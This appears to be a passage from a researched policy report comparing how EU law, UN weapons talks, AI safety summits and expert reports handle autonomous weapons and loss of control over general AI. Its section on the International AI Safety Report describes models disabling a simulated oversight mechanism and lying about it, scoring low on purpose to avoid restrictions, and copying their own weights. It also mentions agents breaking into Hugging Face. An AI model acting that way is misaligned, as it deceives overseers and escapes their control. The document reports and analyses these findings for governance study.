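The drafters defined loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They listed deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and models that improve themselves among its possible sources. The last is close to the worry the expert group had cut from its main text six years earlier.

Signatories to the code must decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, evaluate the model against those levels, and not proceed if the risk exceeds them. They set the levels themselves, much as they do in their own safety frameworks, although the Commission's AI Office can question their choices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

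Developers may build general AI of any capability under these rules, provided that they can satisfy the Commission that the risks are acceptable. The rules also cover some weapons, but not autonomous ones. A company must check whether its model could help a terrorist make nerve gas, but the code's list does not include checking whether an army could use the model to choose targets.

Armies may still benefit from the rules indirectly. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems, whereas the duties in Article 55 apply to the models inside them. A company that puts a powerful model on the European market therefore probably keeps its duties for that model even if a defence ministry is among its customers, but the Act would impose no duties on anyone for a weapon the ministry builds with it.

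### Parliament's calls for a ban

The European Parliament took a much harder line on autonomous weapons than the Act does. In a February 2014 resolution on armed drones, it called for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. In September 2018, in the resolution that the expert group later supported, it urged member states to agree on a common position and work for negotiations on a binding international ban. Parliament repeated the call for a ban in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

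European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025) quotes the 2018 resolution, which defines the weapons to be banned as those that choose and attack individual targets "without meaningful human control". The definition excludes automated and remotely operated systems and is narrower than the ICRC's. Under Parliament's wording, a missile that searches a small area for tanks might escape the ban if its operator had chosen the area and the time, because some governments would call that meaningful control. The think tank found no definition of the weapons in any document that EU legislators adopted after July 2023, so it used the one from 2018.

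Parliament's resolutions are not binding. Its members can vote for a ban knowing that they will not have to negotiate it, pay for it or send soldiers into battle without the weapons. The governments that would have to do these things need unanimity for a common position, and their initial positions differed widely. Taddeo and Blanchard recorded that France's 2016 definition of autonomous weapons was so narrow that no existing weapon met it. The votes are good evidence of what many European politicians thought was right, but weaker evidence of how much they would give up for it.

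### The law in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can therefore impose a substantial fine on a company that neglects the risk of loss of control, but it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use this power.

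The clearest binding EU limit on autonomous weapons is a funding rule. The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development from 2021 to 2027. Its founding regulation bars support for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against people. The fund can still give grants to projects on early warning and on defences against such weapons.

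The rule is narrow, because member states can still develop the excluded weapons with their own money, but it weakens the argument that the Union lacked the power to act. EU legislators could not tell an army which weapons to use, so they decided which ones the Union's defence fund would not help to develop. They could attach similar conditions to other EU defence spending.

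## How autonomous weapons reached the UN agenda

The EU's legislators left rules on lethal force to international law. States discuss such rules for autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties first met on the subject in Geneva in 2014. A few academics had been warning about the weapons since 2007, but for several years hardly any government or large campaign group responded. The danger did not suddenly grow when they did, so something else must explain the timing. The lack of a treaty by November 2026, after twelve years of talks, also needs explaining.

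### Which causes become campaigns

The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why international campaigners take up some causes and ignore others that seem just as serious. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she argued that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. When Human Rights Watch or the ICRC adopts an issue, smaller groups, donors and diplomats start to treat it as a real problem. If the gatekeepers decline, the cause usually stays obscure, however hard its supporters work.

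Carpenter and her colleagues studied the links between campaign organisations' websites, surveyed people working in the field and held focus groups with staff of the central organisations. She also followed three causes closely: compensation for civilians whom armies harm by accident, opposition to infant male circumcision, and a ban on autonomous weapons.

In a related 2014 article, Carpenter and three co-authors reported that the focus groups mentioned five influences on whether an organisation adopts a cause: the people proposing it, the organisation's own mandate and resources, the political climate, the nature of the problem, and relations with other organisations in the network. When participants judged particular causes, they relied mostly on the last two. An organisation might avoid a problem because it seemed to be another organisation's responsibility, or wait until a respected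 partner had taken it up.

Autonomous weapons are a useful test of the theory because Carpenter studied them before and after a gatekeeper took up the issue. In a 2011 article, she used them as an example of a cause that the central organisations had passed over. The weapons sounded like science fiction, and campaigners had no victims to introduce to diplomats. Within two years, Human Rights Watch was leading an international campaign against them.

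The reversal fits Carpenter's theory, but other things had changed too. Arms campaigners had been busy with cluster munitions until states agreed to ban them in 2008, and American drone strikes had since made killing from a distance much more controversial. So the theory explains who could turn the warnings into a campaign better than it explains why they did so in 2012. The focus groups also have a weakness, since staff may give better reasons for their choices than the ones they acted on.

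### From a newspaper article to Geneva

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, warned about robot weapons in The Guardian in 2007. That year the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime that such a weapon committed. In 2009 the two founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. The group had expertise but no field staff, little money and no record of getting treaties signed.

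Human Rights Watch had helped found the campaign that led to the 1997 landmine treaty, and diplomats knew its arms specialists personally. Jody Williams, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign, also took up the issue of autonomous weapons. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Officials had been drafting the directive since well before the report, so parts of at least one government were already paying attention to the issue without pressure from a campaign.

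A coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as its coordinator. The following month Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to suspend work on autonomous weapons while they considered what to do about them. In November the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place in May 2014.

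Eighteen months from a report to a UN meeting is very fast for arms control. It was possible partly because the campaign was asking for little at that stage. A government that wanted autonomous weapons lost nothing by discussing them, and if it feared a ban, it had good reason to prefer the CCW, where it could block any decision.

The ICRC, the other gatekeeper, took part in the talks from the beginning but moved much more slowly, calling for new binding rules only in 2021. Support from one gatekeeper was evidently enough to get the subject onto the agenda.

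### The letters from AI researchers

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, published an open letter that several thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. They called autonomous weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and expected them to become feasible within years rather than decades. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and soon reach terrorists and dictators.

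The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would have allowed defensive systems such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. They also had a professional interest in a ban, because they feared that military uses would turn the public against AI. They compared themselves to chemists who do not want to build chemical weapons.

In August 2017, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the CCW's parties. The founders asked governments only to "find a way to protect us all", although newspapers reported the letter as a call for a ban. They released it on the day a new expert group had been due to hold its first meeting, which the UN had cancelled because some states had not paid their contributions.

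Autonomous weapons were already on the UN agenda by 2014, before either letter was published, but the letters probably helped keep the issue there. A diplomat could dismiss a human rights lawyer's worries about robots as science fiction more easily than the worries of thousands of people who worked on the technology.

Some people warned about both dangers. Stephen Hawking and Musk, whom Hagendorff named among those worried about general AI, both signed the 2015 letter, and the institute that organised it was founded largely out of concern about advanced AI. But the letter does not mention general AI. Its signatories called for a ban on weapons that governments could build soon, and raised their concerns about general AI in other documents, such as the open letters of 2023.

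### What the "killer robots" image gained and cost

The campaign's name gave journalists an image for a dry dispute about how weapons select targets. Without such an image, the subject might have interested only lawyers and engineers. The name also drew on a dislike of these weapons that was already widespread. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that Carpenter arranged in 2013, 55% opposed autonomous weapons.

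A drawback of the term "killer robot" was that it sounds like something that does not exist yet. Human Rights Watch reinforced this impression in 2012 by saying that fully autonomous weapons had not been built and that some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. Critics object that this made weapons already in service look like a future problem. Israel's Harpy, for example, is a flying munition from the 1990s that searches an area for radar signals and dives at their source.

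Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts made a similar point about air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They found that, over several decades, automation had reduced what operators understood and decided, even though a person was still formally in charge. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. They still controlled the weapon and were supposed to prevent such a mistake, but they had very little time or information to work with.

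This objection is strong because the image suited governments that wanted to avoid limits. Like the French and British definitions that Taddeo and Blanchard collected, it placed the weapons in the future and left out the Harpy and the Patriot. However, campaigners could hardly have started with air defence in 2012, since armies had used it for decades to protect soldiers and civilians from missiles. The image probably helped most in getting governments to start talks and did the most harm once they had to write definitions.

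### A strategy borrowed from the landmine campaign

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign against autonomous weapons had copied the strategy of the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They thought the strategy would probably not work because autonomous weapons are too different from those earlier weapons.

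| Weapon | Treaty | Forum | What the treaty covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | CCW | Lasers designed to blind people permanently |
| Anti-personnel landmines | 1997 | Outside the CCW | Mines that a person sets off by stepping on or coming near them |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | Outside the CCW | Munitions that scatter smaller explosives |
| Autonomous weapons | None by November 2026 | CCW | Not settled |

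Autonomous weapons are harder to identify than landmines, which are physical objects that an inspector can pick up. Autonomy is a way of choosing and attacking targets, and drones, missiles, ships and guns can all have it. The same drone may be autonomous on one mission and remotely piloted on the next, with no visible difference. Landmine campaigners could also show diplomats thousands of people who had lost limbs, but it is often impossible to prove that a weapon chose a particular victim by itself.

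The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent, because states agreed to it within the CCW before armies had used the weapons widely. But armies had little need to blind people, and they kept the lasers they used for aiming. Autonomy is much more valuable to them, because an autonomous drone can keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link, and an automated gun defending a ship can react faster than any sailor.

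In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019), Rosert and Sauer also warned against relying on the campaign's main argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology might one day refute it. They preferred the argument from human dignity, which better sensors could not refute. The dignity argument's practical disadvantage is that the CCW's parties, who share a body of law on protecting civilians, have no agreed view on what dignity requires of a weapon.

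### Why the talks produced no treaty

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. By September 2026, 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55%) supported negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). That would be enough to win a majority vote, but it is far short of consensus.

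The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. People remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review new weapons for legality and consider the risk that terrorists will obtain them. The principles also include that the technology should not be described as if it were human.

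The principles did not prohibit any weapon. Most of them restated duties that states already had, so Russia and the United States could accept them alongside states that wanted a ban. At the next five-yearly review conference, in 2021, the parties again failed to agree to start negotiations.

In 2023 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave the expert group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let all of them keep working, because the elements could end up in a treaty or in a voluntary declaration. The Dutch chair collected proposed wording in a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year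 later, 76 states supported negotiations, including some outside the convention.

The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), divided autonomous weapons into those that states may never use and those they may use under conditions. It prohibited using any that cannot comply with the law of war, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. For the rest, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure they can deactivate the weapon in time.

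The prohibitions would have changed less than they seem to, since attacking civilians or using an inherently indiscriminate weapon is already illegal. The limits on time, area and targets would have added more, but the drafters wrote only that states "should" adopt them. The ICRC wanted an outright prohibition on weapons that target people, but the closest the draft came was a recommendation to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects".

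The dispute over definitions had narrowed considerably by then. Under the draft, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. A missile that searches an area for tanks would therefore be covered, even though it does not understand "higher-level intent", which Britain had required in 2018.

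In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) called the definition in the July draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. But states changed it, and the definition they adopted in September covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

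Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. This excluded equipment that merely helps a weapon, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Under the new wording, Sari argues, a networked sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can contribute to an attack. The chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one but avoided terms that delegations understood differently. If so, the parties agreed on the wording but not on which systems it covers, and they will have to return to that question when they negotiate anything binding.

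### What the main military powers wanted

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The United States also sought flexibility over how commanders should exercise human judgment, consistent with its own Directive 3000.09, which leaves "appropriate levels" of judgment undefined. A treaty with fixed limits on time or targets could restrict weapons that American officials can currently approve.

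According to Human Rights Watch, the final text was narrowed in September 2026 after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. It dropped references to designing and developing the weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Its scope shrank from international law as a whole to the law of war, which leaves out human rights law and so most police use. The text still affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment.

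Human Rights Watch is a party to this dispute, but the positions on record are consistent with its account. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey, for example, joined the consensus and then said that references to human judgment and control created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control.

Opponents of a treaty include smaller states as well as large powers. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Lex International, a group that funds advocacy on international law, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. When the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2024, Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained. All six have reason to fear Russia and may not have wanted to give up a weapon that a smaller army could use against a larger one.

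China's position is harder to classify. In a 2018 paper for the talks, it supported the idea of a ban but proposed a definition that would have covered almost nothing. To count as unacceptable, a weapon had to be all of fully autonomous, impossible to switch off once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expected, and such a weapon would be of little use to any army.

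### Votes in New York

Campaigners also worked through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution and no state has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on them in December.

The figures for the full Assembly come from Human Rights Watch (2024) for 2023, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* for 2024, and the UN General Assembly's own record for 2025. The committee votes come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* for 2024 and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* for 2025. The 2026 figure comes from an ICRC statement reported by Anews.

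| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Talks in New York open to all UN members |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | That the CCW finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Vote normally in December | Negotiation of an instrument |

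The vote totals moved up and down slightly, perhaps only because some delegations missed a vote. The requests changed more, from asking the Secretary-General for a report in 2023 to calling for negotiations by 2026, with almost the same number of states in favour. Support for action therefore grew, though the totals do not show it.

Assembly resolutions on disarmament are not binding, so the 2026 vote does not show that 163 governments were ready to sign a treaty. Far fewer states had backed negotiations in Geneva two months earlier. In November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Support for restricting the weapons was very broad, but fewer states backed more specific commitments.

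American policy became more openly hostile. The United States neither opposed the 2024 resolution nor abstained on it, but in December 2025 it voted against a separate resolution on military AI, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the United Nations. The later resolution committed governments to little more than informal exchanges in Geneva.

The Assembly could also start treaty negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in those negotiations or has joined the treaty. States also agreed the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore must choose between a strong text that the main military powers may ignore and a weaker one that they might accept. So far most have continued to seek a treaty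 through the CCW talks in Geneva.

### The missed target and the 2026 conference

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly called for new law on autonomous weapons. Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots. Delegates at a meeting described in the UN disarmament office's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* also understood the goal as concluding negotiations by the end of 2026, though some news reports describe that year as his deadline for starting them.

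The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, was the last real chance to get close to the target. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The proposal failed, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The parties instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

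Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. Campaigners called it watered down. Both descriptions are accurate. The new mandate covers the instrument itself, rather than only elements of one as in 2023. But any state that opposed binding rules in November 2026 can oppose them again in 2028, and the expert group also works by consensus.

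Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to talk "for the 14th year". A government that wants no rules can even benefit from the talks, by citing them as evidence that it takes the problem seriously while it develops the weapons. But the meetings also gave campaigners a shared definition and a growing list of supporters, which they would need for a treaty in any forum.

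### Why the weapons talks leave out general AI

The rolling text of December 2025 does not mention general AI, superintelligence or even artificial intelligence. The 2019 guiding principles do not mention general AI either. Human Rights Watch's account of the final changes in September 2026 includes nothing on the subject, so the adopted report probably does not mention it either.

In New York, states wrote about AI only in connection with armed forces. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) refers to AI in weapons and in "the military domain". It expresses concern about an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for war and weapons reaching armed groups. All of these could happen with existing AI.

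Two clauses of the December draft come fairly close to addressing loss of control. The draft says states should ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation. It also says they should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself. But these clauses concern weapons that an army has chosen to use, and would not cover a civilian system that escapes its developer's control.

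Part of the explanation is legal. The expert group's mandate covers emerging technologies "in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", and the law it works with governs armed conflict. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not a lethal autonomous weapon under the September definition, and no war was involved. The drafters also had good reason not to write about AI, because a treaty limited to AI would not cover autonomous weapons that contain no AI.

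China's 2018 paper defined autonomous weapons as ones that improve themselves and that nobody can stop, which is close to what people fear from uncontrolled general AI. A treaty limited to such weapons would not cover any existing weapon. Campaigners who wanted limits on drones already in use therefore had a strong political reason to keep superintelligence out of the talks, even if they worried about it themselves.

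States that want rules on general AI can propose them in the UN bodies that deal with civilian AI. Proposing them there would not give Russia or the United States another reason to block consensus on weapons.

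## International summits and expert reports on AI risk

Diplomats at the UN weapons talks could leave the risks of general AI to other bodies, but before 2023 no regular international meeting dealt mainly with those risks. The first was the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls it the first of its kind.

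*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) traces worry about general AI to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The worry gained more powerful backers in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The summit followed six months later. Concern about autonomous weapons had taken seven years to get from a newspaper article to a UN meeting. Campaigners against the weapons first had to persuade Human Rights Watch, whereas the heads of AI companies could approach ministers directly.

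### What governments signed

Each summit produced at least one non-binding text that governments endorsed. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration warns of "unintended issues of control" and of harm that could be "serious, even catastrophic".

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the short *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which deals with cooperation in general terms. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the more detailed *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It describes models that might escape oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without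 permission. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement.

According to Business Standard, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) in Paris in February 2025. The fourth summit, held in New Delhi a year later, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The list attached to the AI Impact Summit's declaration (2026) names 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91, probably because some governments joined late.

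| Text | Loss of control | Military use | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No mention | No mention |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | No mention | Chemical and biological weapons only |
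| Paris Statement, 2025 | No mention | Left out: "civil applications and use of AI only" | No mention |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | No mention | No mention | No mention |

None of the five texts mentions autonomous weapons. The only weapons they mention are chemical and biological ones, which the Seoul ministers said a model might help "non-state actors" make or use. Governments were evidently more willing to name dangers from such groups than from their own armies.

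In Paris, the drafters said they had left out military uses "in line with the approach of previous Summits", although neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts contain such a limit. They may have been recording an unwritten understanding. France held a separate event on military AI that week, at which about two dozen countries promised not to let weapons operating completely outside human control make life-and-death decisions. The promise requires them to give up little, since hardly any army wants a weapon that nobody controls at all.

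### Why loss of control dropped out

The growing number of signatories does not explain why the later texts leave out loss of control. The Seoul Declaration doesn't mention it, even though only ten countries and the EU had to agree on the text. The next day, 27 countries accepted the ministers' much more specific wording.

The hosts' priorities explain more, since Britain had called a summit about safety and India wanted one about development. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as widening the subject from frontier risks to AI's role in growth and social inclusion. The Paris text has more in common with New Delhi's than with those of the earlier summits, although The Week groups Paris with them as emphasising frontier risks. The Paris signatories adopted no proposals on thresholds for severe risk, which the Seoul ministers had hoped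 to develop in time for Paris.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, as did China and Russia. That text was easy to endorse because governments mostly "take note" in it of schemes they describe as voluntary. The closest they come to mentioning autonomous weapons or the risks of general AI is a remark that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important.

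The New Delhi declaration does not mention loss of control, although the subject would have fitted in its section on secure and trusted AI. This omission is better evidence of a low priority than the omission of weapons from the Paris statement, whose drafters had excluded all military uses. It could also mean that some governments objected and the hosts did not think the subject was worth a dispute.

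### The International AI Safety Report

The expert report that governments requested at Bletchley Park kept loss of control on the agenda. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, chairs the report. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The report's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

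Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as one of eight risks. They give it about as much space as cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons, and do not rank the eight. Their definition is strict. Loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions would have to come together:

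- The systems have the capabilities to undermine human control, such as deceiving people, evading monitoring, planning over long periods and copying themselves.
- They have a propensity to use those capabilities in harmful ways.
- People deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access to do harm.

The evidence is strongest for early forms of some capabilities. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to pursue it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous capabilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). But models still could not reliably pass the identity checks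 needed to rent computing power, one of the steps needed to spread by themselves.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Experts disagreed widely about the future. Some thought human extinction was plausible, while others expected that those capabilities would never arrive or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

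Their evidence dates from before December 2025. AI agents could then reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, and the length of tasks they could complete had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, this length would have about tripled by November 2026, so the conclusion may not have stayed true for long.

Whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts as loss of control depends on the definition. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how wars not between great powers could affect dangers from AI, cites it among recent loss-of-control incidents. It would not meet the stricter definition, because regaining control was apparently neither impossible nor extremely costly. A government could therefore read in one document that loss of control had already happened and in another that it was still hypothetical,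 even if both had the facts right.

### How the report leaves out autonomous weapons

The report has no section on autonomous weapons or military use, and its scope statement does not mention them. The scope statement does set two limits that might explain the omission.

The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), justified this scope by saying that such AI had advanced especially fast and that its risks were less well understood. More than 100 researchers who met in May 2026 limited their scope in the same way in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), giving self-driving cars as an example of a narrow system they excluded. A missile whose software can only recognise tanks would also be excluded.

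This limit explains only part of the gap. Bengio and colleagues count AI agents and some robotics and navigation models as general-purpose AI, so their subject would include a drone that runs on such a model. The Bletchley governments had set a wider scope. Their definition of "frontier" AI included narrow AI that could cause harm and whose capabilities matched or exceeded those of the most advanced models. This could include some targeting software.

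The 2026 edition also concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It therefore omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition covered. It leaves such broader concerns to others and names the UN's scientific panel on AI as an example. But the panel's mandate excludes military matters, so it does not cover autonomous weapons either.

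It is unclear how much governments influenced these limits. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the panel of government nominees helps shape the report's scope. Bengio and colleagues say the panel gave only technical feedback and the writers had full discretion over the content. These accounts can both be true if the nominees advised and the writers decided. The omission of autonomous weapons is weak evidence of how dangerous the writers think they are, particularly since the writers gave a full section to chemical and biological weapons.

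The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, acknowledges the omission more openly in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The writing group calls military applications "an important part" of AI safety governance but says it will not examine them because its research focus is elsewhere.

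That report also ranks the risks explicitly. It treats crime and other misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing, because these already cause considerable harm. According to the report, catastrophic and existential risks, including loss of control, could have far-reaching consequences, but nobody understands well enough what would trigger them.

Yet the paper recommends stricter precautions where harm would be hard to reverse. It calls for a prompt response to frequent, fast-spreading harms, but for widespread and irreversible ones it calls for tests before deployment, thresholds set in advance and a way to shut systems down. A danger that ranks low on the list of pressing concerns can therefore still require strict precautions.

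### The UN's poll of experts

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN report published in September 2024, puts figures for the dangers of autonomous weapons and general AI side by side, which is rare in an official text. It is the final report of an AI advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023, and it includes a poll of about 350 AI experts from nearly 70 countries. The organisers recruited the experts largely through the networks of the advisory body and the UN's technology office, so they were not a random sample.

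The May 2024 poll asked the experts how concerned they were that harms from AI, existing or new, would become substantially more serious or widespread in each of 14 areas during the next 18 months. About 75% were concerned or very concerned about states' use of AI in armed conflict, second only to damage to the reliability of information, at 78%. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about unintended harm from AI, which included systems acting autonomously in ways nobody intended.

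The experts therefore ranked military AI well ahead of loss of control over that period. The broad wording of the item on armed conflict favoured that result, since it covered software that recommends targets to a human officer as well as autonomous weapons. Armies were also already using AI in several wars in 2024, so it was easy to expect more harm soon.

An expert who thought general AI would arrive in about 2035 and had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone should have answered "not concerned" about the next 18 months, even while believing that no other danger came close. An expert who thought that loss of control was nonsense would have given the same answer, so the poll can't show how experts ranked the long-term dangers. The question was also about an increase in harm, so a grave but stable problem could score low.

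The 18 months ended in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in does not show that experts were wrong to expect no great increase in unintended harm during that time. About one in six of those who were very concerned about such harm expected AI agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025, so they were right about the kind of system but slightly early.

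A survey that covers a longer period can produce different results. When the MIT group asked experts about catastrophes up to 2030, dangerous capabilities and weapons were both among the top five risks. The two surveys also differ in many other ways, but anyone who cites either one as proof of what experts fear most should state the period it covered.

### How the UN divides the subject

The UN addresses civilian and military AI separately. In September 2024 its member states adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact attached. The compact covers the governance of AI in general, along with internet access and data. The pact's commitments on peace and security cover military AI and autonomous weapons, and include a promise to continue the CCW talks.

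In the compact, states also agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution that established them in August 2025 limited both to the non-military domain. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to produce an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, and the first dialogue was scheduled for that July in Geneva.

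That mandate does not prevent the panel from studying loss of control in civilian systems. For example, the panel could examine how a company's AI agents escaped from a test, but not if an army were using them.

The Netherlands and South Korea first proposed separate resolutions on military AI in 2024, through the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. These resolutions cover weapons and other uses, such as intelligence and planning, and mainly call for discussion and for states' views. Autonomous weapons have their own resolutions. A diplomat worried about AI that nobody can stop may therefore have to follow three sets of meetings, each attended by different colleagues from the same government.

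### The summits on military AI

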